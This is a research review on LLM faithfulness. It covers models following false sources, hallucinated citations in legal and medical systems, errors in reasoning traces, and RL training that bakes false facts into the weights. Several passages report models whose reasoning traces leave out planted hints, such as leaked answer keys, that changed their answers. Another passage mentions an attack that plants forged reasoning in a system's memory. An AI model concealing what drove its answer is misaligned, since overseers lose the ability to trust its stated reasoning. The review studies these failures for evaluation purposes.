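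The form of the prompt strongly affected whether models followed a false statement in it or gave the memorized answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues expanded the false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, every model followed it more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. When they instead put an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question, Pythia 2.8B followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%, while some other models followed it less often, by up to 39 points. Rewording the question changed the share of memorized answers by as much as 95 points. A result from a single prompt is therefore a poor measure of how often a model follows its sources in general.

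Commercial chatbots mostly follow the source, even when it is false. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, mainly about films, books and other creative works, and put one false sentence in front of each, such as one naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In another version, the model first answered from memory and then saw the same sentence, introduced as a new source that contradicted its answer. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%.

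In that second version, all five models in the study held on to their answers more often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer 85% of the time for the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 54% for the most-viewed. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to how strongly a model has stored the fact. But the study tested the models on nearly all the questions whether or not they knew the answers, so the answers they gave up about obscure films will often have been guesses.

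Instructions also affected how often the models followed the false sentence. They followed it almost every time when instructed to use only the document, and still did so in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when instructed to use their own knowledge.

For current chatbots, a wrong or outdated document therefore seems to be a bigger risk than the model's tendency to rely on what it learned in training, at least when the input contains one plain statement. The risk from memory probably grows when the search returns documents that disagree. Jeripity Venkata cites two earlier studies, by Chen and colleagues (2022) and Xie and colleagues (2024), in which models preferred the passage that matched what they had learned. If the search returned both notices about the Kell Bridge, a model that had learned the figure of 26 tonnes might use the older one.

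Older experiments seem to conflict on how often models follow a document that contradicts their memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found that they followed a single document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata explains the gap by noting that Longpre's team swapped a name in an existing passage, leaving the rest of the text to fit the original name, whereas Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false claim. This difference probably accounts for some of the gap, since fluent passages also had a larger effect in Fouilhé's experiments. But the two studies are three years apart and used different models, and recent chatbots follow even a single unsupported sentence.

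Models may have particular trouble using sources about facts that change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports work by Marjanović and colleagues (2024) in which models were hardest to persuade about changeable and disputed facts. Changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. People need up-to-date documents most for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found no such effect, but his questions were mostly about things that don't change, like who directed a film.

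Making a model trust its source more can create other errors. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) counted errors on questions where the source conflicted with the model's memory. The model either kept to its memory or accepted the source but took the wrong information from it. The paper compared ordinary RAG with two remedies, which were prompting the model to trust the context and changing how the software picks each word. The totals below are sums of the published rates.

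| Test and method | Kept to memory | Took the wrong thing from the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, ordinary RAG | 13.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% |
| MuSiQue, prompting | 9.0% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| MuSiQue, changed word choice | 7.3% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| SQuAD, ordinary RAG | 16.4% | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| SQuAD, prompting | 9.0% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| SQuAD, changed word choice | 9.0% | 16.4% | 25.4% |

Only prompting on MuSiQue clearly reduced the total. Zhang and colleagues propose that the model instead write down what it believes, compare this with the source and work through the differences. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on SQuAD from 69.5% to 86.3%. They tested only small models, and larger ones may be less prone to this trade-off.

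### Which stages fail in real systems

Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three RAG products for lawyers: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The vendors had made promises such as "hallucination-free" linked citations. The researchers registered their questions in advance and graded the answers by hand.

The legal audit counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support the claim ("misgrounded"). Refusals and correct answers without citations count as incomplete. An accurate report of a court decision that a higher court has since overturned also counts as an error. FaithBench would pass such an answer because it tests only how the model handles the text it is given, while the legal audit tests the whole system, including the search.

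Each product lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with its answers and infer what went wrong. An answer can go wrong for several reasons at once.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
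| Source doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

"Reasoning error" here mostly means misreading the retrieved text, since the researchers saw no reasoning traces. Poor retrieval contributed to errors on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed on about 5% and 20%. Westlaw's search was therefore no worse than Lexis+ AI's, and most of the difference in their error rates came from how the model used the documents. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219, which left more room for at least one error.

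The individual errors resemble those about the bridge. Westlaw attributed a promise about property rights to a court, when it was the defendant, the company behind the game *Second Life*, that had made it. The chatbot similarly mistook the engineer's recommendation for the council's decision. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a text about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name.

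Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected to an early version of the study because it left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the company argued that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for researching primary law and that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for it. This may explain Practical Law's many incomplete answers. But when the researchers got access to AI-Assisted Research, it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The questions were hard by design, so the rates aren't estimates for a lawyer's typical work.

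The age of the study is a more serious limitation. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls it outdated and criticizes people who still cite it against vendors. The study's figures can't be used to judge current products, although errors still occur. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* describes an April 2026 ruling in which a court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, though one case doesn't provide an error rate.

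An audit of answers about scientific papers found a wider range of failures. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a RAG system and had two scientists ask it 68 questions about papers they had written themselves. From the scientists' comments the team derived 20 error patterns in seven categories:

- incorrect answers, including misread text and tables
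- hallucinations, such as invented terms, numbers and citations
- incomplete answers
- misunderstood questions
- failures to combine several papers
- poor formatting, including wordiness and wrong notation
- system failures, such as a search that doesn't deliver the relevant passage

Some of these errors would escape a check of each claim against its source. When asked how diffractive optics are manufactured, the system described their properties and uses. The scientist found most of this true, but none of it answered the question. In another case, the system said that a paper didn't specify the architecture of a microphone array, although the paper's purpose was to describe it.

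One error can also lead to further errors in an answer. The system expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and then gave a coherent explanation of the wrong concept.

The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now old model, because the team wanted one that an institution could run on its own computers. The system's failure rate therefore isn't informative about current systems. The seven error categories should stay relevant for longer, and all of them came up again when ten other scientists examined answers about their own papers.

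### Citations that do not support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, suggests checking whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A link to the bridge's history page passes only the first test. The 2009 notice supports "26 tonnes", but it's no longer adequate for someone driving a truck.

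*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SourceCheckup, a method for the first two tests. GPT-4 writes a medical question based on a web page, and the model under test answers it and lists its sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into statements, the software downloads the sources, and GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. A statement passes if at least one source supports it, even if the model attached that source to a different statement. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4's verdict matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

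Models without web access often invented their links, and only 40% to 70% of the links worked. Search solved that problem, but not the problem of support. In the published version, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of its statements unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one. (SourceCheckup doesn't test whether the statements are true.)

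These two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If every answer had five statements, each with an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 17% of answers would be fully supported, but the actual share was just over half. In some answers, the cited pages probably support very few of the statements.

Later tests of GPT-5 found similar problems. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedic surgery exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, including some attached to correct answers with sound reasoning. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) found that only 49.34% of citations were correct in every bibliographic detail. The paper calls this an upper bound on reliability because it didn't check whether the cited studies supported the claims. But it also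 counted small typing errors as failures, and readers could still find and use many of those sources. Both papers predate the current generation of models.

*Trust, truth and transparency* (2026) tested nine chatbots on questions about surgery. All nine gave references when asked, but four, including the standard version of ChatGPT-5, gave none otherwise.

Even experts can overlook bad citations. In the second part of Martin-Boyle's study, ten scientists commented freely on answers about their own papers, then reviewed the answers again with a checklist based on the error categories. In the first round, all ten noticed misread content, but only one noticed invented citation details, after spotting a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight found such errors according to the paper's table, though the text names only five. Some of the improvement may come from reading the answers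 a second time. Most users who check a citation will know the source far less well than these scientists knew their own papers.

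## Errors inside the reasoning trace

When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a wrong answer, a reader can often find the step that failed, which is hard to do from the answer alone. The kind of failure determines how to fix it.

### Four kinds of error

Yu and colleagues propose a record for diagnosing a single trace, with entries for premise errors, inference errors, propagation and answer–trace mismatches. (A fifth entry records whether the system broke a rule about when to release an answer, which matters only if somebody has set such a rule.)

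Suppose the council has repainted the Kell Bridge every 13 years since it opened in 1904, and a user asks how many times the council had repainted it by the end of 2021. The correct reasoning is 2021 − 1904 = 117 and 117 ÷ 13 = 9.

| Error | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Premise error | "The bridge opened in 1891." | Check the date against a source. |
| Inference error | "2021 − 1904 = 107." | Redo the subtraction. |
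| Propagation | "107 ÷ 13 is just over 8, so eight times." | Redo every step that used 107. |
| Answer–trace mismatch | The trace arrives at nine, but the answer is "eight". | Compare the answer with the result in the trace. |

An error propagates only if a later step depends on it. If the model writes 107 and then corrects it to 117, the inference error hasn't propagated. A false claim that appears twice hasn't necessarily propagated either.

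The evaluator marks each error as confirmed, ruled out or unknown. When a provider shows only a summary of the trace, the evaluator marks errors in the missing steps as unknown rather than ruled out. Agreement between the trace and the answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, because a wrong calculation in the trace can lead to a matching wrong answer.

Premise errors can look like bad logic. Yu and colleagues cite a study of graph coloring, a puzzle in which connected points on a network must have different colors. Models sometimes invented a connection that wasn't in the puzzle and then reasoned correctly from it. Teaching such a model the rules again wouldn't help, because it already applied them correctly.

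Two members of Yu's laboratory independently labelled 48 traces to test how reliably people can tell these errors apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.65 for premise errors, 0.73 for inference errors and 0.86 for propagation. They agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none, in 41 traces. Both used the same division of the traces into steps, which made agreement easier. If one annotator treats three lines of arithmetic as one step and another as three, they may place the same error differently.

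### Two wrong answers that need different repairs

Yu and colleagues apply the record to two traces. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the collection these traces come from, which was built from the output of four models.

In the first trace, the model had to find the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33. Since 33 × 31 = 1023, the remainder is 1, but the model wrote 29. It got three more remainders wrong and multiplied the wrong values together in later steps, so these inference errors propagated. The final answer matches the last line of the calculation, so checking for a mismatch between the two does not detect the errors.

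Replacing the final number with the correct one would leave the faulty derivation in place. The repair has to start at the first wrong remainder and redo every product that depends on it. Because the remainders are multiplied, one wrong remainder can make later products badly wrong. For example, the square of 1024 leaves a remainder of 1, but using 29 as the remainder of 1024 gives 29² = 841, which leaves 16.

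In the second trace, the model has to work out which of three statements, I, II and III, are enough to identify a two-digit number. Steps 2 to 7 correctly show that I and II together give 43, as do I and III. Step 8 then wrongly treats II and III together as sufficient. Both state only that the first digit is one more than the second, so 21, 32 and 43 all fit. This is an inference error, but no later step uses it.

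The model then chose option C, although its own valid results in steps 2 to 7 rule that option out. The correct option was E. This answer–trace mismatch is separate from the error in step 8, so correcting that step wouldn't by itself ensure that the model picks the right option. Somebody also has to compare the options with the results in the trace.

A grader who looks only at the answers would mark both wrong without learning which repair to make. The cases are illustrations and don't indicate how common either pattern is.

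Finding an error in the trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Yu and colleagues describe an audit in which models could accept a valid correction to one step without the final outcome changing. They also warn that a model checking its own work may repeat the false premise it started from, whereas independent evidence can stop the error from spreading.

### Steps that a model gets right in isolation

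A false step might seem to show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tested this by asking models about the same step again, outside the trace. They used 2,500 maths problems and two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights. One version follows instructions and the other is trained to reason. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, served as the judge:

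1. The judge compares the final answer with the standard solution. Traces with a correct answer go no further.
2. In the remaining traces, the judge finds the earliest false sentence that sends the reasoning off course.
3. The judge decides whether this sentence conflicts with the problem or an earlier step, or is wrong in itself. Hu and colleagues call the second kind a factual error.
4. For a factual error, the judge rewrites the step as a self-contained question, and the small model answers it without seeing the trace.

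Hu and colleagues conclude that the model had the knowledge and the surrounding reasoning caused the error if it now answers correctly, and they record a gap in its knowledge if it fails again. They then repeated the analysis of the instruction-following version's traces with a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Result for the instruction-following version | Judge: Qwen3-235B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
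|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Wrong, conflict with the problem or an earlier step | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| Wrong, and the model failed the isolated question too | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Wrong, but the model answered the isolated question correctly | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| *The row above as a share of all wrong answers* | 68% | 59% |

In nearly 70% of the cases with a wrong answer, the model got something wrong in its reasoning that it could answer correctly when asked about it separately. The share was 59% according to the second judge, which still made this the largest category. Real gaps in knowledge were uncommon, and even rarer in the version trained to reason.

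The "facts" in this experiment are mathematical. The judge's instructions give 7 × 8 = 54 and (a + b)² = a² + b² as examples of factual errors. In a trace printed in the paper, a related model correctly lists the 11 proper divisors of 220 but adds them up to 304 instead of 284. Most of these errors would count as inference errors in the record above. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Calderon and colleagues' finding that a trace helps models recall names and dates, and it can't be used to estimate how often a trace corrupts such facts.

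An error that disappears when the question is asked in isolation may also have been random rather than caused by the context. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of sum right 95% of the time, whether or not the sum is part of a longer argument. The experiment retests only the sums it got wrong. The model will get about 95% of these right on the second attempt, and those errors will be wrongly attributed to the surrounding reasoning. A fairer comparison would have the model write the same step several times from the same preceding text. If it nearly always repeated the error there and nearly always avoided it in isolation, the context would be the cause. The rewritten question may also be easier, since it contains everything the model needs and nothing else.

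Hu and colleagues have separate evidence that context can interfere. They had Qwen3-235B add misleading but irrelevant conditions to maths problems while keeping the answers the same. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the instruction-following version's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% and the reasoning version's from 94.8% to 81.5%. On two harder sets, the drops were between 6 and 8.4 points. This shows that the models are easily distracted by irrelevant conditions in the question. Their own earlier steps could plausibly distract them in the same way, but this is untested.

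The study is also limited because it covers only two 4-billion-parameter models, relies on a model to find the false step, and leaves out traces that reached the right answer despite an error.

The paper also proposes a training method. The model writes eight solutions to each problem and then judges whether each step agrees with the other solutions. Training gives more credit to steps that agree, especially with solutions that reached the right answer. After this training, the instruction-following version's accuracy in the error analysis rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, and the share of problems with errors on steps it could answer in isolation fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. Those figures compare the model before and after training, and ordinary reinforcement learning also raises accuracy. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points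 across three models, and took about 40% longer to run. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because all the solutions agree on it.

### Traces that leave out what moved the answer

A reader who knows the subject can see all of these errors in the trace. A failure of process faithfulness may not be visible there, so researchers usually test for one by planting an influence in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it.

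*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models were influenced by a positional pattern in the answers to worked examples, or by an answer attributed to an authority, but failed to mention it. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them. How much the answer depended on the trace varied greatly between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes that work as showing that models could reach the correct answer despite such changes. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model may not have needed the trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and recovered.

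In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to models trained to reason. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones.

Young extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with published weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with hints pointing to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 read the trace and judged whether it openly relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows how often each method found that the trace acknowledged the hint.

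| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
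| A leaked answer key gives this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The word search counts nearly every trace because nearly every trace mentions the professor, but Claude had to judge whether the trace presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A trace can mention the opinion and then give a seemingly independent argument for the same option. Whether that counts as disclosure depends partly on the definition, so a single "faithfulness rate" means little without the grader's instructions.

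By Claude's judgment, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and wasn't strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the grading was broader and the model may have changed. The earlier figures of 25% and 39% aren't necessarily typical of reasoning models.

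Some traces that seem to omit a hint's influence may have had none to disclose. A model's answer can change by chance between two runs, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint. These chance matches distort the disclosure rate most for hints that rarely work. The earlier-conversation hint changed only 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the leaked key, so its disclosure rate of 35.5% may be too low.

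Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognize internally. A simpler explanation is that a short final answer leaves out most of the trace.

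Hints like these are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with different reasoning. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether the Kell Bridge is older than another bridge and when asked whether the other bridge is older. This sign is ambiguous for questions of fact, because a model that recalls dates unreliably might produce different dates each time and draw the correct conclusion from them. Reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

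In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any of its trace predicted this as well as another language model given the whole trace. In those cases, much of what determined the use of the hint was present before the reasoning began. This doesn't prove that the answer was fixed by then, and probes applied after the trace predicted hint use even better.

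The two worked cases come from a collection by Shen and colleagues, in which two experts read traces by four models. They labelled a trace unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer chosen beforehand or if its steps didn't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step. Of the 1,183 traces, 790 had a correct answer, and of these 605 were faithful and 185 unfaithful. The other 393 had a wrong answer, and of these 189 were faithful and 204 unfaithful.

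The experts therefore judged 23% of the traces with correct answers unfaithful, against 52% of those with wrong answers. This seems to contradict *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, which found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and correctness. But the experts could judge only the text, not the model's computation. Gaps and contradictions in the text are signs of poor reasoning as well as unfaithful reasoning, so traces labelled unfaithful because of them will tend to have wrong answers. A model can also show exactly the mistake that misled it, as in the 189 traces with wrong answers that the experts judged faithful.

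### Citations added after the fact

Process faithfulness has no exact counterpart in an answer based on a document. Anyone who has the document and the answer can check source faithfulness by comparing them, but checking process faithfulness would mean comparing the reasoning trace with a computation that nobody can read directly. The document also exists independently of the answer, whereas the same model produces both the answer and the reasoning that is supposed to explain it.

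In answers from sources, the nearest equivalent to a reasoning trace is a citation, which suggests that the model took the statement from the cited page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, treat citations as a kind of self-explanation for this reason. They call a citation faithful if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this, the citation is correct. But it is unfaithful if the model answered from memory and then looked for a document that agreed, even though the output would be the same.

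To test whether a model's citations show where it found its information, Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command R+, added them to a different document and ran the model again. If the model then cites the altered document, it is probably matching words rather than reporting its source. Command R+ cited the altered document 57% of the time when the document was relevant but the model had not cited it before, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document. These percentages cover only the cases in which the model repeated the original statement in the second run. Command R+ also writes its answer without citations before it writes a version with them, which may encourage it to add citations afterwards.

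In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which otherwise doesn't mention Ledger or the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

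The control is the rate at which the model cites the same passage without the added words. For a passage the model had ignored, this rate is zero, so every new citation is due to the added words. For a passage the model already cited elsewhere in the answer, the rate is 100%. Khan and Bhuyan found that the model still cited such passages 79% to 90% of the time with the added words, so the words made these citations slightly less common. Without the control, the same figures would look like rampant unfaithfulness.

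When the altered passage was one the model had previously ignored, the model moved its citation to that passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of statements on two question sets based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third Wikipedia set, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates differ too much for a single figure to describe the model.

The researchers also tested three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B to search for answers, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. None of them cited more faithfully than the original model. Two were indistinguishable from it, and the third, R-Search, was 3 points worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but it could have missed a smaller one. The researchers also gave the models fixed passages, although the models had been trained to run their own searches.

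Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of these results. The model was instructed to use only the passages, and the altered cartoon passage did contain words from the answer, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following instructions. The test may also miss unfaithful citations. If a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that properly supports the answer, it may keep citing that passage even when a few words from the answer are planted in another.

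An unfaithful citation is often less harmful than an unfaithful trace. If the cited page supports the statement, the reader has good evidence for it, however the model produced it. The same is true of a valid mathematical proof in a trace. Process faithfulness matters more when someone needs to know what the answer depends on. For example, a doctor may need to know whether a suggested diagnosis is based on the patient's scan or on a colleague's guess in the prompt.

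### False facts that training makes permanent

A false step can have effects beyond its own trace. A system that saves its reasoning for later tasks can reuse a saved error, and Yu and colleagues cite an attack that exploits this by planting forged reasoning in the system's memory. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that errors can also enter the model's weights.

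In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at each question, and a grader checks only the final answers. Training then makes the whole text of a successful attempt more likely, including its trace. In the paper's example, a model writes in its trace that Mount Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 meters tall, drops both claims, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". The reward for the correct answer also reinforces the false claims.

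Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set was about stories and articles that the models had studied beforehand, and the other was general trivia. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false facts from the traces of successful attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false fact as one option and three plausible distractors. The researchers saved the model at the start of training and at eight later points, and tested each saved version. The memorization score m of a false fact h is

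m(h) = (average recall of h after the model wrote it) − (recall of h just before)

Recall is 1 if the model chooses the false fact and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model writes a false fact between the third and fourth of the eight later points. If it didn't choose that fact at the third point but chose it at four of the remaining five, the score is 4/5 − 0 = 0.8, or 80 percentage points.

The average score was 4.83 points. For comparison, false facts that the researchers extracted from the models' answers to questions outside the training scored only 0.17. All six models showed the effect on both sets of questions, and it persisted through a second round of training. A common technique that discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point reduced the score by only about half a point.

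Retracting a false fact did almost nothing to stop the models from learning it. In each of the six models, the scores for retracted and unretracted facts differed by at most 0.18 points. This makes sense because training raises the probability of each word in a successful attempt, including words the model later retracts. The retraction only keeps the error out of that trace's answer.

The effect was generally strongest for the hardest questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this comes from how the training method weights successful attempts. The method subtracts the question's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one attempt succeeds, its weight is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ 2.65. If seven succeed, each has a weight of (1 − 0.875)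 / 0.33 ≈ 0.38. In this example, a false fact in the one successful attempt at a hard question gets about seven times as much reinforcement as one in a successful attempt at an easy question.

The models also became less likely to reject these false facts. When "none of the above," the correct answer, replaced one of the distractors, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had reinforced the false fact.

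By GPT-4.1-mini's count, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the traces contained a false fact, depending on the model and the set of questions. This includes guesses that the reasoning models later rejected. Yu and colleagues report that traces with a false fact also end in wrong answers more often, though hard questions may cause both the false facts and the wrong answers.

The multiple-choice options didn't include the truth, so a rise of about 5 points means that the models became more likely to pick one false claim over others, not that they will start telling users that Mount Everest is in Arizona. The models also became more likely to write the false fact in response to the original question, which is closer to normal use. All six models are fairly small, the largest having 30 billion weights, so the study can't show how much this process adds to the errors of leading commercial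 models.

Developers could try to reduce these errors by checking the factual claims in each trace during training and penalizing the false ones, but this would take a lot of work for long traces. In mathematics, models often find a solution by trying ideas and abandoning those that fail, and a penalty on every false statement might train them to stop trying ideas that might fail.

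## How each kind of error is counted and detected

To count the errors in a trace, an evaluator has to divide it into steps, decide whether each step states a fact or draws a conclusion, and choose what evidence to judge it against. Each of these choices affects the count.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset that labels both false facts and invalid inferences in the same traces. Its main part has 704 questions, 1,002 answers with written reasoning and 3,360 steps. Some questions are about sport or general knowledge, some combine two facts from Wikipedia, and some ask for an estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three models from around 2022, including GPT-3, wrote the traces when prompted to reason step by step.

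### Labelling facts and inferences separately

Jacovi and colleagues split the labelling into two tasks because it is hard to check facts and logic at the same time. In the first task, annotators read the whole trace and mark each step as factual, logical or both. They then decide whether each logical step follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming that every stated fact is true. In the second task, annotators compare a factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and mark whether each paragraph fully supports the step, partly supports it, contradicts it or does none of these. Five annotators label each item.

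One example asks whether California or Texas has more people:

| Step in the trace | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Texas has 39.53 million people. | Factual | False (the real figure is about 30 million) |
| California has 39.24 million people. | Factual | True |
| So Texas has more people than California. | Logical | Valid |

The third step is false but counts as valid because it follows from the two figures. The trace therefore has one premise error and no inference error. Fixing it requires looking up the population of Texas and redoing the comparison.

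REVEAL doesn't measure propagation. Once a logical step is invalid, the correctness of later logical steps is undefined.

| | Factual steps | Logical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 1,979 | 1,250 |
| Fully supported, or valid | 43.8% | 87.5% |
| Traces with at least one step that failed | 77.3% | 18.5% |

A step without support isn't necessarily false, so these results may overstate how much worse the models were at facts than at logic. The annotators found no support for 38.6% of the factual steps. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of these unsupported steps by hand, ten from each set of questions, and found that 19 were false. For 13 of the 21 true steps, the search had returned relevant paragraphs, but confirming the step required further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another six, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs, and the other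 two had similar problems with the evidence.

If the same proportion holds for all the unsupported steps, about 18% of factual steps were unsupported and false. About another 18% had only partial support or contradicted the evidence, so the share of factual steps that were false was probably between 18% and 36%. The corresponding figure for invalid logical steps was 12.5%. The models probably made more mistakes about facts than about logic, but by a much smaller margin than the table suggests, and a sample of 40 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The estimation questions also inflate the unsupported share, because Wikipedia rarely covers topics such as how much water a school uses.

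One remedy is to let the checker search the web and mark facts it can't verify. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) used a language model with web search to check the facts in reasoning traces, and a small human review found the checker's verdicts almost always correct. The researchers discarded traces containing facts the checker couldn't verify. This avoids counting unverified facts as false, but the discarded traces may well contain the most obscure facts, which models also get wrong most often.

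### How well people agree

People often disagree about whether a step is wrong. The table shows how well labelers agreed in REVEAL, in the 48 traces that two people labeled for Yu and colleagues, and in a newer dataset from *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026). The scores are Krippendorff's alpha for REVEAL and Cohen's kappa for the other two, and 1 again means perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Annotators | What they judged | Agreement |
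|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Five per item, from a pool of 13 | Whether evidence supports a fact | 0.49 |
| REVEAL | Five per item, from a pool of 13 | Whether an inference is valid | 0.46 |
| Yu and colleagues | Two laboratory members | Premise errors | 0.653 |
| Yu and colleagues | Two laboratory members | Inference errors | 0.730 |
| GRACE | Two per trace, trained on the error types | Whether the source supports a step | 0.82 |
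| GRACE | Two per trace, trained on the error types | Type of error | 0.75 |

The higher scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that annotators have improved. REVEAL's annotators had four options for each fact and relied on what the search returned. Yu's two annotators were colleagues and used the same division of the traces into steps. GRACE's annotators had the complete source and first decided whether each trace was suitable for the task. Agreement was slightly higher for facts in REVEAL but higher for inferences in Yu's traces, so the scores also don't show which of the two is harder to judge.

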